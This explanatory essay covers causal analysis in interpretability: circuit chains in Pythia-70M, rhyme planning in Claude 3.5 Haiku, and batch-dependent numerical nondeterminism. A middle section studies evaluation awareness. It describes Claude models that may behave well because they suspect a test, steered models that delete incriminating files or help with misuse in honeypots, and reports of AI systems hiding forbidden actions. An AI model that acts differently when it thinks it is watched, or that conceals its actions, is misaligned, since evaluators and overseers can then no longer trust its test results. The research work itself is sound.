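Given a text with items numbered 1, 2 and 3, the small language model Pythia-70M predicts "4". Marks and colleagues (2024) traced this behaviour to a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features that combines two mechanisms. One copies elements of lists from earlier in the text. The other promotes the next item in a sequence, and it starts from a single succession feature in the attention part of layer 3, which no other feature in the circuit feeds into.

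The succession feature must have causes, because the network computes everything from the input. The method had left them out because it kept only features with a large enough effect on the final logits. Mueller ran the same method again with one change, measuring effects on the succession feature's activation instead of on the logits. This produced two chains that lead to it:

| Layer | Numbers | Commas |
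|---|---|---|
| 0 | Particular numbers | Every comma |
| 1 | Sequences of numbers in any order | Commas within lists of numbers |
| 2 | Increasing sequences of numbers | Commas and items in comma-separated lists of numbers |

The chains also show that the feature responds mainly to sequences of numbers, although the original circuit analysis described it as a general mechanism for ordered lists.

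The number detectors cause the succession feature to be active, and the succession feature raises the score of "4", but it doesn't follow that the number detectors cause the "4".

### Why a cause of a cause may have no effect

Mueller uses a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder, and wouldn't have survived without ducking. But the hiker would have survived if there had been no boulder. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, so each event in a chain can depend on the one before it even though the last doesn't depend on the first.

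The same thing happens in a network when a state raises one downstream value and also an equal value that opposes it. In this invented example, $a$ is a number detector, $b$ is the succession feature, $d$ is a feature that suppresses "4", and $y$ is the lead of "4" over the next-best token:

$$b = 3a, \qquad d = 3a, \qquad y = 1 + b - d.$$

| | $a$ | $b$ | $d$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
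| $b$ set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| $a$ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ set to 0, $d$ kept at 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

Switching off $a$ switches off $b$, and switching off $b$ changes the answer, but switching off $a$ does not change the answer. In a linear network, the effect of one value on another is found by multiplying the weights along each path between them and adding up the results. Here the two paths from $a$ to the answer cancel, because $3 \times 1 + 3 \times (-1) = 0$.

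In the last row, keeping $d$ at its actual value makes the answer depend on $a$. Halpern's modified definition allows us to keep $d$ fixed in this way, so it counts $a = 1$ as an actual cause of the answer. But suppose the causal model of the hiker includes a variable for whether the boulder passes the hiker's position. If we keep that variable at "yes" and remove the boulder's fall, the hiker never ducks and is hit, so the boulder's fall counts as a cause of survival. Few people would accept that, so the last row is weak evidence that $a$ helped to produce the "4".

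Lewis defines causation so that any chain of dependences is enough, and his definition therefore also makes the boulder a cause of survival. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl deny that causation is always transitive. They also discuss Hall's suggestion that there are two kinds of causation: production, which is transitive, and dependence, which is not. Ablation and patching measure dependence.

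### When an effect does pass along a chain

Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, worked out when a chain can be trusted. Suppose $B$ depends on $A$, and $C$ depends on $B$. Then $C$ depends on $A$ if two further conditions hold:

- For every value that $B$ can take, some value of $A$ produces it.
- Every causal path from $A$ to $C$ goes through $B$.

Since $C$ depends on $B$, some other value of $B$ would change $C$. By the first condition, some value of $A$ gives $B$ that value. By the second condition, $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, so setting $A$ to that value changes $C$ too. The path through $d$ in the invented example breaks the second condition.

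Halpern also gives a less demanding set of conditions, which concerns only two values of each variable. Changing $A$ from $a_1$ to $a_2$ must change $B$ from $b_1$ to $b_2$, and $C$ must differ from its original value when $A$ is $a_2$ and $B$ is $b_2$. For a researcher who can rerun the network, checking these conditions is about the same as changing $A$ and looking at $C$ directly.

Mueller argues that neural networks will seldom meet either set. Many neurons influence $B$, so one neuron $A$ can rarely give $B$ a required value by itself. There are also many paths around $B$. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP neurons, so two neurons four layers apart are connected by about 29 billion paths that pass through one neuron in each of the three layers between them. Any particular neuron in those three layers is on only one in 3,072 of these paths. Other paths skip layers, because every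 component adds to the same running sum.

The running sums at all positions after a layer together form a bottleneck, and Mueller suggests that chains through them would be transitive. They meet the second condition but not the first, because a single neuron can move the running sum in only one direction, and later layers may not use that direction even though they depend on the sum as a whole. A bottleneck of this size is also hard to interpret.

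Effects can still pass along a chain that meets neither condition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". Inhibiting its features for Dallas weakened its features for Texas, and the model output other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the second condition fails. But the shortcut and the longer path both make "Austin" more likely, so their effects add up instead of cancelling.

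Researchers building a circuit may therefore omit real steps if they keep only features that noticeably change the output, as happened with the number detectors. But keeping every feature that affects another feature in the circuit includes too much. Mueller's search for the causes of the succession feature also found features that respond to numbers in citations, perhaps only because the test texts contained many citations.

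Mueller's advice depends on the purpose. Editing or shrinking a model may require only the components that affect the output. Someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on new inputs should keep some of the earlier steps, and use varied texts to filter out features like the citation ones. Readers should take each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two states it joins. Mueller did not test whether the number detectors' effects on "4" cancel out, and those effects may just be too small to pass the original method's threshold.

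### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written most of the second line before choosing a rhyme, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to lead up to it.

To find out, they used attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen and colleagues describe in detail. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each take their input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the running sum at layer $\ell$, the features' activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

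$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. A graph for one prompt then takes four steps:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder, and add error terms equal to whatever it gets wrong on this prompt.
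2. Fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The direct effects between features are now linear.
3. Draw an arrow from each feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ that it affects, with strength $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them.
4. Remove the features and arrows that contribute little to the output.

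The last step typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand.

In the graph for "rabbit", the important features were active on the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model had written any of the second line. These supported features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit".

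Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in the original model:

- They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the newline.
- They suppressed the "rabbit" features and looked at the middle of the line, where the model had written "like". The wording changed to one that suited "habit".
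- They let the model rewrite the whole line after an intervention, with 500 samples per experiment. The model restructured the line to reach a final word that matched the intervention.
- They added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases the line ended with the added word.

The newline state can affect the last word in two ways. Later positions can get information from it through attention, and it can influence the words in between, which then make a certain ending more natural. The first test kept the words in between unchanged, so it measured only the first route, while rewriting the line allowed both.

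Suppressing "rabbit" is evidence about what caused the original line, because it interferes with a state that was present on that run. Adding "green" to other poems shows that a state at the newline can steer a line, but not that such a state produced the original lines. The model had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme, so the feature was strong enough to override the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say the transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

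### The substitute model and the strength of the interventions

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model. The substitute reproduces every activation and output on the prompt exactly, but only because error terms supply whatever is missing, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Without error terms, the best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* points out that error terms, which nobody can interpret, often carry a substantial part of the causal influence in these graphs. Fixing the attention weights also prevents a graph from showing why a head took information from one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and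 that the published cases are successes.

Cross-layer transcoders can also omit a real step from a chain of causes. Suppose layer 1 computes $a$, layer 2 computes $b$ from $a$, and layer 3 uses $b$. Because a layer-1 feature can contribute directly to layer 3, the transcoder can imitate layer 3 without any feature for $b$. Training favours this shorter version because it penalises active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this in a small logical network whose true mechanism was known. It also found preliminary signs of the problem in language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. This error seems more likely to make the graph miss a planned word than to make it show one that the model didn't plan.

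Lindsey and colleagues tested the original model, so they did not rely on the graph alone. But their interventions pushed features outside their normal range, which can produce effects that no natural state would. They generally inhibited a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original activation, although transcoder features are never negative without intervention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "rabbit" leads "habit" by 3 logits, and the planning features contribute 2 of these. Setting the features to zero reduces the lead to 1, so "rabbit" stays ahead. Setting them to minus twice their original value gives $1 - 4 = -3$, which puts "habit" ahead. The second result shows that the features influence the choice, but not that the choice depended on their being active.

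In a separate experiment on antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to add features at six times their natural activation. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that they don't give the strength they used for the poems. The same intervention had no effect at other tokens, which is some evidence that the ending didn't change merely because the intervention was strong.

### Tests on open models in 2026

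Jacopin looked for the same effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders in seven combinations. In all seven, adding a feature for a different rhyme word worked at only one token, as in Claude. But that token was the last or second-to-last in the prompt, right before the rhyme, and interventions at the newline did nothing. The new word became probable enough to change the text in only two combinations, where its probability rose to 0.48 and 0.85.

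Random features also tended to have their largest effects at the last token, though these were much smaller. An intervention there has a short path to the output, so finding a single effective token is not evidence of planning. The result for Claude is harder to explain this way, because the newline is several words before the rhyme.

Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, while Lindsey and colleagues traced them back from the line the model wrote. Jacopin's method could easily miss a feature that represents a plan. Two further tests addressed other differences between the two studies. In the first, the small models wrote the whole line after an intervention at the newline. In 703 of 720 samples, the added word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme didn't change.

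The second test used no transcoder. Jacopin copied the whole running sum at the newline, in every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. If the newline state determined the rhyme, the model should have switched to the other poem's rhyme. It did so in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This is good evidence that the newline state has little control over the rhyme in these models. It doesn't rule out a plan there, because later positions can still get the rhyme directly from the end of the previous line. Jacopin describes the findings as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it.

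Size may explain some of the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from a model's activations. In the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, only larger models had information at the newline that could support planning. But a probe can't show that a model uses the information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half of their couplets but used little planning. So a model's ability to rhyme isn't evidence that it chose the rhyme in advance. The strongest evidence for planning a rhyme still comes from one model, whose internals only Anthropic can examine and alter.

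### How much of the mechanism anyone needs

Attribution graphs were part of a long-term effort by Anthropic's interpretability team to explain fully how its models work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards research likely to help with AI safety within 18 months and new work describing models' cognition at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

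Showing that one state affects the output doesn't require a complete account of the computation. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line, and that finding holds although most of the graph is unexplained. But a chain of links from an early state to the output isn't enough to show that the early state affects the output, because untraced paths may cancel the effect. The simplest test is to change the early state and see whether the output changes.

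Lindsey says one reason for the shift is the need to investigate misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, meaning what actually caused its behaviour in that particular run.

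## Suspecting a test: whether a model's suspicion causes its good behaviour

Developers test models by, for example, giving them a chance to delete incriminating files. If a model refuses while its internal states represent the situation as a test, that representation may have caused the refusal, and the model may act differently in real use. In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

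The term "evaluation awareness" covers both a model's internal representation of being in a test and a written remark that it is in one. A model can have the representation without writing the remark, and neither guarantees good behaviour.

### Represented, written down and acted on

Anthropic measured both in Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and reported the results in the system card released with it. To find unstated suspicion, it used an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns an activation into a short written description. In automated audits, where another model plays out scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed some form of evaluation awareness, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the 7.6%, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from coding work inside Anthropic showed unstated suspicion.

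These rates depend on the tool used to measure them. A probe that Anthropic built from contrasting prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. The gap between the suspicion a model states and the suspicion it represents internally also matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

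Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports similar readouts alongside both good and bad behaviour. In one long simulated conversation, a user had become heavily dependent on the model. The model kept directing the user back to friends and a therapist, while the readouts described a graded exercise. In other cases the readouts described a fake environment and a test of whether the model would refuse, and the model complied anyway. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model and had been flagged as concerning by Anthropic's monitoring, so they don't show how common either pattern is. But they show that representing a situation as a test isn't enough to make the model behave well. The representation could even make behaviour worse, if the model assumes that its actions in a fake environment do no real harm.

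*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. A judge model gives the score after an investigator has reviewed the transcript and the readouts. This review doesn't establish what Mythos would have chosen without the awareness, so the score doesn't measure the awareness's effect on behaviour. cheema argues that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

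### Steering away from suspicion

To test for a causal effect, researchers steer the model, which means adding a fixed direction to its running sum, or subtracting one, while it works. They often find the direction from pairs of prompts that differ in the concept of interest. If $h(p)$ is the activation on prompt $p$, and the pairs are $(p_i^+, p_i^-)$, then

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(p_i^+) - h(p_i^-)\right], \qquad \tilde{h} = h - \alpha v.$$

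A positive $\alpha$ suppresses the concept and a negative one strengthens it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes four directions made this way, each from a single pair, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Ten more directions came from learned features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream".

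Strong suppression can push activations outside their natural range, as with the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 at every token, including any where the concept was already absent, so activations probably left that range at some tokens.

### What happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5

The main test was a set of 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company, has been leaking the company's techniques to students, and can delete the evidence during a maintenance window when nothing is logged. Anthropic also used scenarios about research sabotage and financial crime.

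| | Honeypots | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that mentioned a test | over 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Bad actions, no steering | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bad actions, suspicion suppressed | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | up to a few per cent | 0% |
| Bad actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 | about 11% | over 40% | not given |

All fourteen directions reduced the written remarks on the honeypots, but most left the rate of bad actions at 0% or raised it to 1–5%, and the largest rise was to 8–9%. The program always picked the highest-scoring token, so random sampling can't explain the changed responses.

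In research sabotage, the model mentioned a test every time, yet suppression only slightly changed its behaviour. If suspicion accounted for most of the improvement over Claude Sonnet 4, and the steering had removed that suspicion, the rate of misbehaviour should have risen much closer to 40%. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training was more sensitive to suppression, and misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Claude Sonnet 4 when some directions were suppressed. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably explains part of the fall in bad behaviour over training, and that the model had also improved in ways that don't depend on it.

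Suppression also made behaviour worse in 50 automated audits, and settings with fewer written remarks tended to have more bad behaviour. Anthropic gives two possible causal explanations for this trend. The representation may cause both the remark and the good behaviour, or the model may behave well because it has written the remark, which then becomes part of the text it is continuing. One could test between these by keeping the remark in the text while suppressing the representation. If the good behaviour continues, the remark probably sustains it.

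The leaked-techniques scenario provides a little evidence on this. Without steering, the model refused to delete the files and wrote nothing about a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model deleted them. Suppression can't have worked by removing a remark about a test, since the model hadn't made one. However, the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which Anthropic describes as unusual for this model's natural misbehaviour, so the steering may have weakened its reasoning in general.

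### How much the random directions rule out

Anthropic repeated the honeypot test with ten random features in place of the chosen ones. The random features also reduced the model's written remarks about suspecting a test, though by less than the chosen features did. Any sufficiently strong disturbance therefore seems to reduce such remarks. None of the random features led to bad actions.

Suppose the best of the chosen directions caused bad actions on 9 of the 100 prompts. Its effect is 9 − 0 = 9 percentage points, each random feature's effect is 0 − 0 = 0, and the difference is 9 points. But this compares the best of fourteen directions with ten random features that nobody selected for their results. Ten is also a small sample. Even if 26% of all features could cause some bad actions at this strength, there would be a 5% chance of drawing ten that caused none.

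It is fairer to ask how many directions in each group had any effect. Take the ten chosen features and the ten random ones, and suppose that exactly five of the twenty caused bad actions, all of them chosen features. If the effects had nothing to do with how Anthropic chose the features, the probability of this would be

$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5} = \frac{252}{15{,}504} \approx 1.6\%.$$

If only two of the chosen features had worked, the probability would be 24%. The case for a specific effect therefore depends more on how many of them worked than on the 9% maximum.

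The comparison also covers only features. Anthropic gave the chosen and random features the same length, so they shifted the activations by the same amount. The four directions from contrasting prompts varied in length, so one of them could have had a larger effect just because it was longer.

The strength of steering also matters. Anthropic adjusted it by hand to get the largest visible effects without badly degrading the output, and excluded garbled responses. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for other behaviours. It picks the strength that changes the behaviour most while staying within explicit limits on how much capability the model loses. It then fixes that strength before testing on new examples, so researchers can't choose a strength because it happened to work on the final test.

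Random features are also a weak control because they may differ from the chosen directions in more than meaning. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines which controls a researcher needs before attributing an effect to the concept named in a direction's label. One candidate uses the same prompt pairs but randomly reverses which member of each pair counts as positive. The resulting direction comes from the same kind of text but may still contain some of the target concept. For example, if every pair differs in exactly the same way, reversing some of them gives either zero or a direction on the same line as the original. *SteerCheck* notes that earlier research had not measured how much of the target concept such a control retains.

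### Suspicion of tests or suspicion of people

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built better control directions from pairs of neutral sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". It built the three target directions from an automated set of prompt pairs about recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Steering with each of the three reduced written suspicion and moderately increased bad behaviour in the audits, although the model still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The experiments used an early version of the model.

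The increase was by far the clearest in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose only slightly, with no transcript scoring above 4 out of 10, and effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. If the model behaved well mainly to pass tests, one might expect all of these to get worse. Because the increase was concentrated in misuse, the steering may instead have made the model less wary of its users. A direction for "this is a test" might easily also partly represent "this person may be trying to trick me", because both fit a request that looks contrived.

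Anthropic had raised a similar possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, where suppression had also modestly increased cooperation with misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's two interpretations. The model may be more likely to help real users with misuse than the tests suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

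The Sonnet 4.5 results have the same ambiguity. In the audits, two directions labelled "Fake or suspicious content" and "Fictional (vs. real) scenario" increased several kinds of bad behaviour, but neither label refers to tests. A model that refuses because it classifies the situation as fiction may well behave differently when the situation is real, so fiction raises nearly the same safety worry as tests. General caution is different because a cautious model would still be cautious in real use. An edit that removes caution along with suspicion of a test violates Woodward's condition M2 and makes the model look less safe than it is.

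Anthropic considered a related objection to its Sonnet 4.5 experiments, that a direction might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. It thinks this is less likely because the prompts it contrasted don't refer to good or bad conduct, and the features' typical texts don't suggest ethics either. But the labels can't settle the matter, and neither can the angle between a suspicion direction and an ethics direction, because *How Far Can You Steer?* treats such similarity as a separate question from whether steering one behaviour changes another. Finding out would require steering along the suspicion direction and measuring how the model handles ethical questions that no one could mistake for a test.

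### When suppression changes nothing

Suppressing suspicion had no effect in the financial crime test, and some directions had no effect in the other tests. Suspicion may play no part in those responses, but there are other possible explanations.

The steering may have left the suspicion mostly in place. Mowshowitz notes that in the Opus 4.6 experiments it reduced written suspicion but had little effect on unwritten suspicion, so a fall in written remarks is poor evidence that an intervention worked. The steering direction may also match the concept badly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that averaging the differences from several prompt pairs approximates a behaviour badly when those differences point in different directions. The directions for Sonnet 4.5 each came from a single pair, so there are no other pairs to compare them with.

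Null results are easier to interpret when researchers also try the method on models where they already know the answer. Hua describes a project that trained several models to act differently in evaluations, so researchers know that signs of a test change these models' behaviour. If intervening on a direction fails to remove the difference in such a model, a null result from the same method in an ordinary model is only weak evidence that suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour.

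Good behaviour may also be overdetermined. Even under the most effective direction, at least 91 of the 100 honeypot responses stayed good. In some of those runs, suspicion and the model's trained aversion to harm may both have been active, and either would have been enough for a refusal. Suppressing only suspicion can't distinguish this from a case where suspicion had no effect.

Natural variation between runs provides some further evidence. Anthropic sampled 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and measured four of the suspicion features. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted good or bad behaviour slightly better than chance, and the prediction was even weaker when Anthropic measured them on the prompt alone. The features therefore explain little of why the model behaved well on some runs and badly on others. Suspicion could still be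 an important cause. If nearly all the honeypots look like tests, the model may be suspicious on nearly every run, and a cause that is present on every run explains none of the variation between runs.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* makes an argument that doesn't require access to the model's internals. Some parts of the evaluation gave the model so little context that it could have met identical situations in real use, and its behaviour improved there too. Suspicion of being tested can't easily explain that improvement. By June 2026, the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and Anthropic said evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

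### What would justify the causal claim

A convincing experiment would start with pairs of scenarios that offer the same opportunity to misbehave, only one of which looks like a test. Researchers would check that the model's representation of a test differs between the two. They would then patch the test-like run by replacing that representation with its value from the realistic run, rather than subtracting an arbitrary amount. If the model now misbehaves, and equally large changes to its representations of fiction, general caution and unrelated subjects don't make it misbehave, its good behaviour on that run depended on its representation of a test. The patched model would also have to do as well as before on ordinary tasks and still recognise misuse by real users.

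The reverse patch would test whether suspicion is sufficient for good behaviour. If the model misbehaves in the realistic scenario, and adding the representation of a test makes it behave well, then suspicion can produce good behaviour as well as sustain it. No published experiment on Claude includes all of these steps. The results for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview support the weaker claim that states related to suspicion contribute to good behaviour in some scenarios.

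Whether a model's suspicion of a test is worrying for someone deciding whether to deploy it depends mainly on the simple counterfactual of whether it would still behave well without that suspicion. If suspicion and an aversion to harm are each enough for a refusal, suspicion may count as part of the actual cause, but the model would refuse without it. This redundancy makes causes hard to identify, but it is reassuring as long as the aversion to harm is also active in real use.

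## Rounding differences and flipped bits: hardware states that change answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its weights are unchanged and the program always picks the highest-scoring token. The difference then comes from a hardware state, which is a physical condition of the machine running the network, such as the order in which a chip adds numbers or the charge in a memory cell. Engineers can deliberately set many of these states, as researchers do with activations, and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run.

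### How a chip stores and adds numbers

Computers store most of a network's numbers in a binary form of scientific notation. One bit $s$ gives the sign, a group of bits gives the exponent $E$, and the remaining bits give a fraction $f$ between 0 and 1. Apart from a few special codes, such as those for zero and infinity, the value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-b} \times (1+f),$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset. The number of fraction bits is also fixed, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. Three formats are common in language models:

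| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbours from 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000095 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.0078 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0625 |

Every addition rounds its result to a number the format can store, so the order of additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1.

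*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example. On an ordinary computer, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ equals 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ equals 0.1. Near $10^{20}$, even the 64-bit format used here can only store numbers that are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect.

### One prompt, 80 answers

Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

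A model's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. The server processes requests that arrive together in a batch, so the batch size varies with traffic. With a large batch, each core of the chip can compute whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle. The software then splits a sum into parts, gives them to several cores and combines the partial results. The batch size affects the order of addition and therefore the rounding, which slightly changes the logits. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, this change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

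To test this, Thinking Machines rewrote normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add up many numbers, so that the order of addition for one request does not depend on how many others are in the batch. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The new version is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model.

This is a clean intervention on a hardware-level variable. It stops the batch size from affecting the order of addition, as Woodward's condition M1 requires, and leaves the prompt, the weights and the rule for picking tokens unchanged. If the server's load also affected the text in some other way, the texts could still have differed.

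The experiment explains why the runs differed. It doesn't show which order of addition led to "Queens" on a given run, because the new software always uses one fixed order, and that order had to produce some text. An engineer could establish the cause on one run by repeating it with the order from a run that produced "New York City" and checking whether the text changes.

### Why random timing was the wrong explanation

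A popular explanation was the timing of parallel threads, the many computations that a graphics chip runs at once. If the threads finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive, the total will vary at random. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation in which thread scheduling determines the order of addition.

Some programs do add numbers this way, but Thinking Machines points out that language models normally don't when producing text. Their standard operations combine partial sums in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last bit, even though the chip was running many threads. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will also return the same answers. The variation seems random to a user only because they can't see or control everyone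 else's requests.

Later experiments support this. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text alone twice before running it in a batch, and no prediction changed between the two solo runs. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. For one model, batch size changed the logit gap for more than half of the predictions when texts were 256 tokens long, but for none when they were 512 tokens long. Random timing would not produce this pattern. An engineer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that batch size doesn't affect the model.

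In both explanations, the order of addition is the immediate cause, but the remedies differ. Making the threads finish in a predictable order would not have helped here, because the order of addition would still have depended on the batch size.

### Why only near ties are affected

The margin $g$ is the gap between the logits of the two leading tokens. If rounding changes the margin by $\delta$, the second token overtakes the first only when $g + \delta < 0$.

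Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 next-token predictions by a small model in FP16 when texts were processed alone and when the same texts were processed in a batch of 32. The texts were fixed in advance, so a changed prediction couldn't affect later ones. Only 62 predictions (0.19%) changed, all with margins below 0.05. They made up 4.4% of the 1,405 predictions with margins that small.

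They also compared the three formats on the same number of predictions. None changed in FP32, 45 changed in FP16 and 320 changed in BF16. The smallest nonzero change to a margin was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected, since BF16 has three fewer fraction bits and $2^3 = 8$. In both 16-bit formats, about half of the margins did not change, because the difference was so small that rounding removed it.

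Larger models behave similarly. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, and found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. In four of the models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates. Even at these low rates, a long text is likely to contain a change. At Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 0.48% on one set of mathematics problems, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a 99% chance of at least one change if the steps were independent.

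A token therefore changes only when there is both a rounding difference and a near tie. Fixing the order of addition removes the rounding difference. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead tried to remove the near ties by training a small model with a penalty for narrow margins. The number of changed tokens fell from 197 to 128, but accuracy on mathematics problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes happened at the same typical margin as before, so the training had made near ties rarer but no less likely to change a token.

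### Where the rounding difference acts

A language model stores vectors called keys and values for each earlier token, so that its attention heads can use them for later tokens without recomputing them. Chu and colleagues tested whether rounding differences build up in this store, called the KV cache, until they change the text. They compared a batched run with a reference run that had a fixed order of addition. The difference in the stored vectors stayed small and flat until the first changed token, where it jumped, by a factor of 12 to 60 for the keys in the last layer. The changed token can easily explain the jump, since the model was now storing vectors for a different token.

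In a further test on four models, the stored vectors were replaced with those from the reference run, but only at the positions where the texts diverged. An average of about one to two and a half replacements per text made every text match the reference. The small differences at all the other positions remained, so they were not enough to make the texts diverge.

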